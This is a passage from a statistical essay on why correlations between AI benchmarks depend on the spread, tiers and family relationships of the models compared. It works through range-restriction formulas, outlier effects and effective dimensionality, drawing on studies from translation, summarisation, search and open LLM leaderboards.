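The six models in the worked example, which had a rho of 0.66, form two capability tiers, which are groups of models of similar overall strength separated by a clear gap. In the upper tier, benchmark A ranks models 1 to 3 as 1, 2, 3 and benchmark B ranks them as 3, 1, 2, so rho within that tier is −0.5. Rho is also −0.5 within the lower tier. The benchmarks mostly disagree about models of similar strength, and the positive overall correlation comes entirely from the gap between the tiers.

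### How much correlation tiers produce on their own

Suppose there are k tiers with m models in each. Both benchmarks put the tiers in the same order, but their rankings inside each tier are unrelated. Rho within a tier is then zero on average, and the formula for rho gives zero when the sum of d² is m(m² − 1)/6. Each model stays in its tier on both benchmarks, so its rank difference is the same in the whole list as within the tier. The expected sum over all k tiers is therefore km(m² − 1)/6. Putting this sum and n = km into the formula for rho gives

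expected rho = 1 − (m² − 1) / (k²m² − 1) = m²(k² − 1) / (k²m² − 1)

For two tiers of three models, the expected rho is 27/35, or 0.77. The example's rho is lower because its rankings within the tiers are partly reversed, not just unrelated. With k tiers, the expected rho approaches 1 − 1/k² as the tiers get larger, which is 0.75 for two tiers and 0.89 for three.

Kendall's tau is lower than Spearman's correlation here. Both benchmarks rank every pair of models from different tiers in the same order, while agreements and disagreements within tiers cancel out on average. With k tiers of m models each, the expected tau is therefore the share of pairs that span two tiers, m(k − 1)/(km − 1), which approaches 1 − 1/k as m grows.

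The table gives the values for large tiers. In the last column, the benchmarks rank the models within each tier in exactly opposite orders.

| Number of tiers | Expected rho, unrelated inside tiers | Expected tau, unrelated inside tiers | Rho, reversed inside tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With three tiers of models, the correlation between two benchmarks can pass 0.8, the cut-off above which Navasardyan and Davtyan call benchmarks substitutes, even if the two rankings are unrelated within each tier. With four tiers, it can pass even if the benchmarks rank every pair of models within a tier in opposite orders. Tau is harder to inflate in this way. When the rankings within tiers are unrelated, it takes four large tiers to pass 0.7 and more than five to pass 0.8.

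Sets of models commonly fall into tiers because developers release models in small, medium and large sizes, and a new generation is often better than the last at nearly everything. A model's size and release date are often enough to guess its tier without running either benchmark.

### What happens when the spread narrows

The same effect occurs without distinct tiers. It depends on capability spread, or how far apart the models are in overall strength. Researchers who study entrance exams call the problem of a narrow spread "range restriction". They face it because they can compare exam results with later grades only for the applicants who got in.

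Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's standard formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. The formula also works in the other direction. Let r be Pearson's correlation between benchmarks A and B in a wide population, and let u be the standard deviation of the A scores in a narrower population divided by their standard deviation in the wide one. Then

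r in the narrower population = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If r is 0.9 and the spread shrinks to 30% of the original, the correlation falls to 0.27/√0.263, or about 0.53.

The drop occurs because the differences between models shrink while the disagreement between the benchmarks stays the same size. With a correlation of 0.9, the A scores explain 81% of the variance in the B scores and leave 19% unexplained. Cutting the standard deviation of A to 30% of its original value cuts its variance to 9%. If the total variance of B was 1 at the start, the explained part falls from 0.81 to 0.07, while the unexplained part stays at 0.19. A now explains only 28% of the variance in B, so the correlation is the square root of 0.28, or 0.53.

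If the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation across all models is 0.9, keeping only the better half of the models on A reduces their spread on A to 60% of the full group's and the correlation to 0.78. Keeping only the top tenth reduces the spread to 41% and the correlation to 0.65.

The formula assumes that the two benchmarks are linearly related and that B scores scatter equally around the line at every level of A. Scores near a benchmark's maximum often violate both assumptions. The formula applies to Pearson's r, and only approximately to rho. For benchmark scores, it is therefore better for estimating how large the effect can be than for computing a corrected value.

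It also assumes that people selected the models by their scores on A, which Pfaffel and colleagues call direct range restriction. Indirect restriction, where the selection uses a third variable, is probably more common with AI models, because people tend to pick "frontier models" by general reputation or a composite index. The drop can then be larger. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlates at 0.95 with an index, narrowing the spread on the index to 30% of its original value lowers the correlation between the benchmarks to 0.44.

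Random error in the scores makes close models hard to order even when two benchmarks test exactly the same thing. *STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two benchmarks built from separate sets of N datasets. Each pair of models contributes

[erf(|Δ| × √N / 2σ)]²

where Δ is the true gap between the two models, σ measures the noise in the results and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. The expected tau is the average over all pairs. A pair contributes 0.47 if its true gap is one standard deviation of the noise in the measured gap, 0.91 if it is two and 0.99 if it is three. Adding a much weaker model to the comparison adds many pairs that contribute almost 1, so it raises tau without making either benchmark any better at separating the others. This is also one reason why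 Perlitz and colleagues found lower agreement among neighbouring models than among random subsets of the same size.

### Why there is no single true correlation

The 0.9 and the 0.53 both correctly describe how the benchmarks are related, but in different populations of models. The gap between them doesn't mean that the 0.9 is inflated or that the 0.53 is an artefact of looking at too few kinds of model.

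Under the formula's assumptions, predicting a model's B score from its A score gives the same typical error in the wide and narrow populations. If the standard deviation of B scores is 10 points in the wide population, that error is 4.4 points, which is small compared with the differences between models. In the narrow population the standard deviation is only 5.1 points, so the error is almost as large as the differences someone would want to predict. A can therefore replace B for judging whether a new model belongs with last year's models or this year's, but not for choosing among this year's three best models.

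The British psychologist Cyril Burt described a version of this mistake more than half a century ago. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, he called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among admitted candidates. An exam may predict that order poorly and still be good at separating admitted candidates from rejected ones. With AI benchmarks, readers usually make the reverse mistake of taking a correlation computed over models of all strengths and applying it to a few similar ones.

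Correcting for range restriction requires knowing which population to correct to. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* calls this the main problem with such corrections, even though hiring has a natural reference population in everyone who applies for the job. Benchmarks have no equivalent, since "all language models" could mean every model ever released, every model still on sale or every model that has been tested. The choice can change even the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao found opposite signs for one pair of benchmarks when they compared them over 4,576 models and over a subset of 188.

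### Epoch AI's correlations and the effect of release dates

The median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks is a good example of a number that depends on spread. The same goes for its medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. (Its analysis gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the two medians. The opening of the analysis and the newsletter of Epoch AI agree on these values, and the newsletter gives the number as 15.)

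Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested on a benchmark "matters substantially". General capability rises with release date and with the computing power used in training, so models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. METR Time Horizons would therefore probably correlate more strongly with a third benchmark, even if both tests were equally close to it in what they measure. Epoch AI also says that the wide range of release dates helps explain some high correlations for METR Time Horizons and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although current models differ on both.

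By the tier formula, two large, well-separated generations of models would produce a rho of 0.75 even if the benchmarks showed no agreement within either generation. That is slightly higher than Epoch AI's median of 0.73, which covers models from a wide range of dates. The benchmarks may still agree about models of the same generation, but this median doesn't show that they do.

The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is also hard to interpret. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.79 drops to 0.68 if the spread narrows by about 28%. If the models shared by benchmarks from different categories had that much less spread, they could account for the whole difference. If they had more spread, they could instead hide a larger difference between categories.

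Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension dominates the scores. Individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are high partly because the index uses the same benchmarks as inputs.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about very high correlations between benchmarks from different categories. They attribute such correlations to which models were sampled, not to a meaningful relationship between the benchmarks. One of the correlations they report is based on only five frontier models, and the strongest model overall tended to score highest on both benchmarks.

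### Strong and weak multimodal models

Zhang and colleagues compared strong and weak models using results for over 100 multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. MMBench, one of the benchmarks, divides its questions into types such as reading text in images, judging spatial relationships and recognising celebrities. They computed the correlations between question types separately for the 50 models with the highest overall MMBench scores and the 50 with the lowest.

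The correlations were much higher in the bottom group, where most pairs of question types had Spearman and Pearson correlations above 0.6. Two other benchmarks, AI2D and SEED-Bench, had the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a weak model that improves its basic abilities gets better at everything at once, while strong models already have the basics and differ in how they handle more complex tasks. On this view, strong models have more profile diversity, meaning that models of similar overall strength differ more in what they are good at.

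That may be true, but a difference in spread would have the same effect. Weak models can range from almost useless to fairly good, while the best 50 may all lie within a few points of each other. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread of either group. If two question types had a correlation of 0.6 in the bottom group and the top group had half the spread, the formula would give a correlation of 0.35 in the top group, even if the abilities were related in the same way in both groups.

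Another of their experiments suggests that spread is at least part of the explanation. They drew random samples of questions from 18 benchmarks and checked how well each sample reproduced the ranking from the full set. The top 50 models needed many more questions than the bottom 50 to reach a correlation of 0.95. On RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, the top group needed nearly 80% of the questions. This is probably because the top models' overall scores are closer together relative to the random error in a sample. Differences in what models are good at cannot explain much of it, since a random sample contains roughly the same mix of question types as the whole benchmark. Such small gaps between overall scores would also lower the correlations between question types.

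Score ceilings could add to the effect. If most strong models answer nearly every question of some type correctly, one or two mistakes decide their order. Among the top 50 models, questions about an image's topic and questions about its scene had low Spearman correlations with the other question types, but a high Pearson correlation with each other. This pattern would be expected if most models scored near the maximum on both types and a few scored lower on both, because the low scorers would dominate Pearson's r while the ranks of the rest would be close to random. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that judging a whole image is a different kind of task from recognising its details. A scatter plot of the scores would help distinguish these explanations.

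Grouping models by overall score also lowers the correlations between question types. The overall score is made up of the scores on each type, so if two models have the same total, the one that does better on one type must do worse on another. If a benchmark had two equally weighted parts and every model had the same total, the correlation between the parts would be −1. The narrower the range of totals in a group, the stronger this effect.

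The most direct test would be to compare a weak group of models with a strong group of equal spread and see whether the correlation still differs. Perlitz and colleagues found the lowest agreement among models of medium strength, which gives some reason to doubt that strength alone explains the difference.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that such analyses leave out models that do poorly on everything. That makes sense for comparing strong models. But for someone choosing a small model to run on a phone, the weaker group may be more relevant, and the higher correlations would then be the right ones to use. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the measured redundancy depends on which models are selected.

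A change in correlation is easier to interpret when the models stay the same. Zhang and colleagues compared four visual math benchmarks on 37 models. MathVista had the lowest correlations with the other three, and 30% to 40% of its questions fall outside traditional mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues removed its general questions about images, its correlations with the others rose significantly. Because the models were the same, the change in questions must have caused the rise.

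### Outliers in machine translation

Researchers in other fields ran into the same problem when they tested automatic metrics against human judgement. These metrics are programs that score the output of translation or summarisation systems, and comparing their scores with human ratings works just like comparing two benchmarks.

The Conference on Machine Translation originally used Spearman's rho to compare metrics with human ratings. It switched to Pearson's r in 2014 because rho heavily penalized metrics for misordering systems with almost equal scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems can inflate r. In the 2019 English-to-German data, 20 of the 22 systems were fairly close together and two were far worse. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original sentence, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over all 22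 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. The correlation for BLEU, the most widely used metric, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.81.

Outliers inflate a rank correlation less because a very weak system is simply ranked last, however low its score. If a metric put the two worst systems last in the right order and ranked the other 20 at random, the expected rho would be about 0.25. A rank correlation becomes badly inflated only if a sizeable share of the models is clearly weaker than the rest, as in the tier calculation.

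Outliers can also lower a correlation. For English-to-Russian translation, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and the metric's correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because scoring a terrible system wrongly is a real fault in a metric.

The competition's organisers had noticed that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation dropped towards zero or below when they kept only the best few systems. This could have meant that metrics fail on good translations. To test this, Mathur and colleagues kept the number of systems constant and moved a window of four or eight systems up the ranking, from worst to best. They found no consistent trend with quality, and the correlations for windows of four varied widely. On German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly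 with human ratings over the systems ranked second to fifth and had a correlation of −1 over the top four, even though the two sets share three systems. They concluded that they had too little data to say whether metrics are worse at judging good systems, and suggested that the low correlations may depend on how close the systems are in quality.

### Close pairs in summarisation

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, computed tau between automatic metrics and human ratings, first over all pairs of systems and then only over pairs with similar metric scores. On a dataset of 16 summarisation systems, BERTScore, a metric based on a language model, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest 20%.

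ROUGE, the most popular metric, did worse. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that new systems typically improved on earlier ones by about half a ROUGE point. When they kept only pairs of systems whose scores differed by half a point or less, tau fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to 0.0 on another.

The 25 systems in the second dataset fall into low, middle and high groups by ROUGE score, with around five points between groups, plus one outlier. With three equal groups of eight, the expected tau would be 0.70 if ROUGE and the human ratings ranked the groups in the same order but were unrelated within each group. The actual tau was 0.73.

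These estimates for close pairs are uncertain. The closest 20% of pairs among 16 systems are only 24 pairs, and people rated just 100 summaries per system, so the human ranking was unstable. Some of the drop may come from noise in the human ratings rather than from the metrics. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for more ratings of similar systems.

They also recommend that developers of metrics report the correlation for several sizes of gap. This would be useful for benchmarks too, since readers could look up the agreement for gaps like those between the models they are comparing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested small gaps between recent language models. It took pairs of models within three places of each other in the upper half of the ranking and predicted their order on one benchmark from their scores on others. Predictions from eight benchmarks were correct more often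 than predictions from four. The extra benchmarks were therefore not fully redundant for close models, although part of the gain may come from averaging out noise.

### Weak systems in search and other fields

In information retrieval, Sanderson and Soboroff had found by 2007 that tau tends to be higher when the systems have a wide range of scores. The effect can be large. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) disputes a claim that language models can replace people in judging which search results are relevant. The claim rested on a tau of 0.89 between two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgements and the other on a language model's. Clarke and Dietz found that tau was 0.84 without the 15 weakest systems, 0.51 among the top 20 and 0.56 among the top 15.

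The overall tau hardly reflects agreement about the top systems. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and only 190 (7%) consist of two systems from the top 20. If the order of the top 20 had been random, the overall tau would have dropped by less than 0.04. Noise may explain some of the disagreement at the top, since people had judged only 27 queries.

Studies of other tasks have mixed results. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) found that most metrics for grammar correction agree less with human judgments of modern neural systems than of older ones, and that they cannot separate the best systems. But the modern systems also rewrite sentences more freely, so they differ from the older ones in kind as well as quality. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weak systems inflated the correlation for its automatic method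 of grading long reports, and found nearly the same correlation in a subset of high-priority systems as in the full set. A correlation can therefore stay about the same when systems are removed, especially if the remaining ones still differ widely in quality.

Whether weak systems are a problem also depends on what someone wants to learn from the correlations. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, built a large set of search systems by combining standard components in every possible way, and compared eight ways of scoring them. Dropping the weakest quarter of the systems consistently lowered tau but hardly changed which scoring methods looked most alike. With 100 systems and 50 search topics, the ranking of the 28 pairs of methods by similarity stayed the same except that two adjacent pairs swapped places.

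Someone who only wants to find the most similar pair can therefore leave the weak systems in, but removing them may change whether tau passes a fixed cut-off. Ferro's result depends on applying every scoring method to the same systems, so that removing some affects all pairs similarly. In most tables of AI benchmarks, the shared models vary from pair to pair, so the pair with the highest correlation may simply be the one whose shared models differ most in strength.

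## How related models and the mix of models change the result

The confidence intervals so far were calculated as if every model were a separate observation. But many models on public leaderboards are sizes, versions or fine-tunes (copies trained further on extra data) of the same base model. If one member of a family happens to do unusually well on two benchmarks, its relatives probably do too, so the same coincidence enters the correlation several times. Fifty models may therefore amount to far fewer than fifty independent observations.

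### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise correlation. It has a simple approximation when the two benchmarks, A and B, are unrelated. Suppose n models form families of m members each. Two members of the same family have a correlation of a between their scores on A and b between their scores on B, while models from different families are unrelated.

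If the scores on each benchmark are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is roughly the average of x × y over all models, where x and y are a model's two scores. Its true value is zero, and its variance is

(1/n²) × sum over all pairs i, j of (correlation of i and j on A) × (correlation of i and j on B)

The sum includes each model paired with itself, which contributes 1. If the models were unrelated, nothing else would contribute, and the variance would be n/n², or 1/n. In families, each model also has m − 1 siblings that contribute ab each, so the variance rises to (1 + (m − 1)ab)/n. The effective number of models is therefore

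n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

With 50 models in ten families of five and a = b = 0.8, this is 50/3.56, or about 14. The table shows other cases for 50 models.

| Correlation between siblings on both benchmarks | 25 families of 2 | 10 families of 5 | 5 families of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 43 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 14 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Kinship between models doesn't raise or lower the average correlation between unrelated benchmarks, but it makes large chance correlations more common. The typical size of a chance correlation is 0.14 with 50 unrelated models and 0.28 when kinship reduces the effective number of models to 14. For related benchmarks, the formula is only a rough guide. If it held there, the 95% interval around a rho of 0.8 would widen from 0.65–0.89 to 0.40–0.94.

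The loss depends on the product of a and b, so related models reduce the effective sample size only if they resemble each other on both benchmarks. If they are alike on A but no more alike than unrelated models on B, ab is zero and the 50 models still count as 50 independent models.

A researcher can estimate *a* as the share of the variance in A's scores that lies between families rather than within them. Fine-tunes of one base model often have similar scores, which makes *a* high. Families that range from tiny to very large models can make *a* low, because their members differ so much in overall strength. A value of 0.8 is therefore more plausible for a leaderboard full of fine-tunes than for a table with a few sizes from each developer.

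### Resampling whole families

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recomputing the result. The ordinary version draws individual models, which treats models from the same family as independent. A family bootstrap draws whole families instead. With ten families, each round draws ten, some of them more than once, and recomputes rho over all their members. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval.

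*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests language models on research ideas, did the same with test items. Its 1,200 comparisons between proposals came in 200 groups of six, with the same background literature within each group. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the models' ranking. In the example of 50 models that count as 14 independent ones, the interval would be almost twice as wide.

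The family bootstrap is less reliable when there are few families. A resample of ten families contains only six or seven different ones on average, and one large family can dominate the result. A simpler check is to leave out each family in turn and see how much rho changes. Some duplicates can also be removed before the analysis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for instance, kept only one row for each model that had scores at several settings.

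The boundaries of a model family aren't always clear. Linguists have the same problem when they compare related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that grouping languages by family captures only part of their dependence, because some members are more closely related than others. Linguists increasingly use family trees instead. A tree may not be enough for AI models, since one model can derive from two others. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

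### Evidence that related models behave alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on the HELM questions, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

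On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8, after accounting for the models' accuracy and other features. Two related Llama models on HELM agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Grouping models by their published family names may therefore leave some closely related models in separate groups.

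More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that separate families of strong models are not fully independent either. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong option, or give the same correct answer and be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

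*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. Across the questions, the results of two models had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By one measure of overall variety, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure applies to combining the models' answers by vote, and it would understate the number of effectively independent models when correlating benchmarks. If all models tend to fail the same questions, their results correlate, but this doesn't make the scores of models from the same family more alike than those of models from different families.

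How similar models in the same family appear also depends on which score a researcher uses. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated how strongly two models' scores would correlate across different sets of test questions. For the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the median correlation was 0.71 within families and 0.50 between models from different providers. In a family of five fine-tunes they trained, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all questions from two benchmarks. It was 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores, because the smaller benchmark contributed most of the random variation in that average. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark.

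Yang and Chen also calculated an effective number for the case where a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best. Under the correlations they considered, 27 related versions inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. For a correlation between benchmarks, the effective number depends on how far related models share their position relative to other models on both tests, so these figures can't be applied there.

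### Predicting scores from kinship

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method from genetics to measure how closely language models are related. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 texts, let it continue each one 32 times and compared the first four characters of the continuations. The method counts models as closely related if they often continue a text in the same way. The study covered 111 open and 45 closed models. The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five descendants of Mistral 7B, whose history is public.

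They then used the distances to predict the open models' scores on six benchmarks. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they trained the predictor on all families but one and tested it on the one left out. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, so the predictions explained about half of the variance. The average correlation within families was 0.64, although some of these correlations were based on very few models.

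A model's resemblance to other models therefore roughly predicts its benchmark scores. The method also worked for model families not used to develop it, so resemblance between families also helps predict scores. But this resemblance may not come from shared ancestry. Strong models may continue texts in similar ways because they are strong, in which case the measured distance between models partly reflects overall strength.

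### Two kinds of diversity

"Diverse", as in the diverse set of models often recommended for comparing benchmarks, can mean that the models vary widely in overall capability or that they are good at different things. A wide spread in capability usually raises correlations, as follows from the earlier formula for range restriction, while differences in what the models are good at lower them.

A simple model shows how the two interact. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its overall strength plus a departure specific to that benchmark, and the departures on the two benchmarks are unrelated. If S is the standard deviation of overall strength and P that of the departures, the correlation between the benchmarks is

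S² / (S² + P²)

| Model population | S, in points | P, in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many generations of general-purpose models | 12 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Recent models with different strengths | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Recent models with nearly the same profile | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Many generations, including specialists | 12 | 12 | 0.50 |

The ratio of S to P determines the correlation, which resolves an apparent contradiction between two findings from earlier sections. Perlitz and colleagues found lower correlations among models close together in the ranking. Those models had a narrower spread but probably kept most of their differences in profile, as in the second row. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute very high correlations among a few frontier models partly to their having "so little capability diversity". In their set, the strongest model overall tends to be the best at everything,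 as in the third row, so their "capability diversity" is closer to profile diversity than to spread. It is hard to tell whether their five models really had such similar profiles, because a high correlation among so few models may also be luck.

Adding related models can affect both the spread (S) and profile diversity (P). Adding five sizes of one family mostly increases the spread, because the larger sizes tend to be better at everything, and this raises the correlation. Adding a version tuned for mathematics and another tuned for conversation increases profile diversity, which lowers the correlation.

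*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much the set of models can matter. It compared a test of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks with a test of whether models recognise safe behaviour as safe. The rank correlation was −0.64 over seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 over 18. The first value was weak evidence, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.4 in either direction with seven models. Another safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU over the first nine models and 0.16 over 20. A drop of that size is harder to explain by chance, and the added models may have had different profiles.

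### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao measure the variety in a whole table of scores with a single number, effective dimensionality or ED. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, divides the variation between models into independent directions. The first direction captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, then

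ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

ED is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and k if it is spread equally over k directions. For k benchmarks with equal variance, it is also

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. This has the same form as the effective number of models, with benchmarks in place of models. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.96 have an ED of 1.04, and two unrelated ones have an ED of 2. Because the correlations are squared, two benchmarks that rank the models in opposite orders can also have an ED of 1. Sha and Zhao describe an ED of 1 as meaning that all tasks rank the models the same way, which is true only if the correlations are positive.

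They applied ED to 22 benchmarks, mostly using each model's result on each item, and got values from 1.2 to 33. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29 over 153 models, while a test of function calling with 20 named categories had an ED of only 1.5. The high values are not counts of separate abilities, since ED in simulations was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of dimensions. In BigCodeBench, only eight directions were stronger than in randomly shuffled data, and only the first one or two reappeared reliably when they split the models into random halves.

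ED also depends on the models tested. BigCodeBench's ED fell from 29 to 7 when it was computed with ten models instead of 153. The ranking of benchmarks by ED is more stable. It did not change when Sha and Zhao cut six benchmarks to the same size, 300 items and 50 models. They therefore call ED a property of a benchmark together with a model population, and recommend it for screening.

### Does an ED of 1.7 mean 28% independent information?

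The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an ED of 1.66 across 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao divide this by six and conclude that "only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information" and that the other 4.3 scores are redundant. These conclusions don't follow from the ED, for several reasons.

The largest direction accounts for 75.6% of the variance and almost completely determines ED. If the remaining 24.4% lay in a single second direction, ED would be 1.58. If it were spread evenly over five more directions, ED would be 1.71. ED therefore barely differs between a suite with two signals and one with six when one signal is much stronger than the rest.

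Noise raises the supposed share of independent information. If a seventh column of random numbers were added, with the same variance as the average benchmark, ED would rise from 1.66 to 2.16. Dividing by the number of columns, the share would rise from 28% to 31%, even though the random numbers add no information about the models.

A low ED doesn't mean that the scores can be recovered from each other, either. Six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.72 between every pair would also have an ED of about 1.66. Even the best linear prediction of each benchmark from the other five would leave a third of its variance unexplained. Some of that variance could be noise, but ED doesn't measure how much.

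For the same reason, a small change in ED is weak evidence that a benchmark adds nothing. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard changed ED by less than 0.02, and Sha and Zhao conclude that the other five benchmarks already capture everything it measures. In the example with six equal correlations, removing any one benchmark would change ED by only 0.04, although a third of that benchmark's variance is unique to it. A better test would be to predict MMLU-Pro scores from the other five benchmarks for models left out of the calculation. The ED of 1.66 does show that most of the variation between these models lies along one direction.

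### BBH, MMLU-Pro and the composite ranking

The case for redundancy is much stronger for BBH and MMLU-Pro. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between the two benchmarks and recomputed it in seven subpopulations, including Qwen models, Llama models and several size groups. It ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 among Qwen models. They call the redundancy a fundamental property of the pair rather than an artefact of the population.

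The correlation stays high in all seven groups, but the groups all come from the same leaderboard of open models, and some overlap. The difference between 0.88 and 0.97 also matters in practice. For normal data, a rho of 0.96 means that the benchmarks order about 9% of model pairs differently, while a rho of 0.88 means about 15%. The 0.88 is for the largest models, which many users care about most.

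Sha and Zhao also tested how the choice of benchmarks affects the leaderboard's average score. The ranking without MMLU-Pro had a tau of 0.946 with the original, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. MMLU-Pro and BBH could still be redundant. Even if MMLU-Pro were an exact copy of BBH, dropping it would change the average, because the weight of what they both measure would fall from a third to a fifth.

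Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12%. The model that leads with equal weights ranks only 441st on MATH, a set of competition problems. This fragility comes from disagreement between the benchmarks, although Sha and Zhao attribute it to redundancy. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of positive weights could change the leader.

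### MATH and MuSR

The correlation between MATH and MuSR (a test of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries), the pair mentioned earlier, was about 0.5 over all 4,576 models and −0.64 over the subset of 188. The subset contains the models with public results for each part of the benchmarks, and it overrepresents well-known models.

Sha and Zhao call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole population is reversed within its groups, and they name model size as the cause. That could happen if larger models did better on both benchmarks while models of the same size had to trade one ability for the other. Their own checks don't support this explanation:

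| Models | Correlation between MATH and MuSR | After accounting for model size |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,576 | about 0.5 | 0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Subset of 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| Subset, 14 to 35 billion parameters (111) | −0.68 | |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters (50) | −0.30 | |

The last column gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of size. If size explained the reversal, the two partial correlations should be similar, but they still have opposite signs. MATH and MuSR were also positively correlated in all seven subpopulations, some of which are size groups. The 188 models must therefore differ from the others in some way besides size. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or training style. For example, if well-known models tend to have similar overall scores, a model that is better on one benchmark has to be worse on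 another.

Relatedness among the models makes the correlation of −0.64 less certain, but probably doesn't account for it. The reported 95% interval runs from −0.71 to −0.54. If the 188 models came in families of ten with a = b = 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 28 independent models, and the interval would widen to roughly −0.83 to −0.31.

Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect opposite results on MATH and MuSR. That advice applies to models like those in the subset, but the positive correlations in the size groups are evidence against extending it to the whole leaderboard.

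The sign of the correlation matters to anyone who averages the two scores. If two standardised scores have a correlation of r, their equally weighted average has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each of them, and no other positive weights raise both correlations. When r is −0.64, this value is 0.42, so the average represents neither benchmark well. It is 0.87 when r is 0.5, and 0.99 for BBH and MMLU-Pro.

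### From weak models to strong ones

Sha and Zhao also sorted the 4,576 models by average score and computed ED in overlapping windows of 500 models. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The benchmarks therefore overlapped most for upper-middle models.

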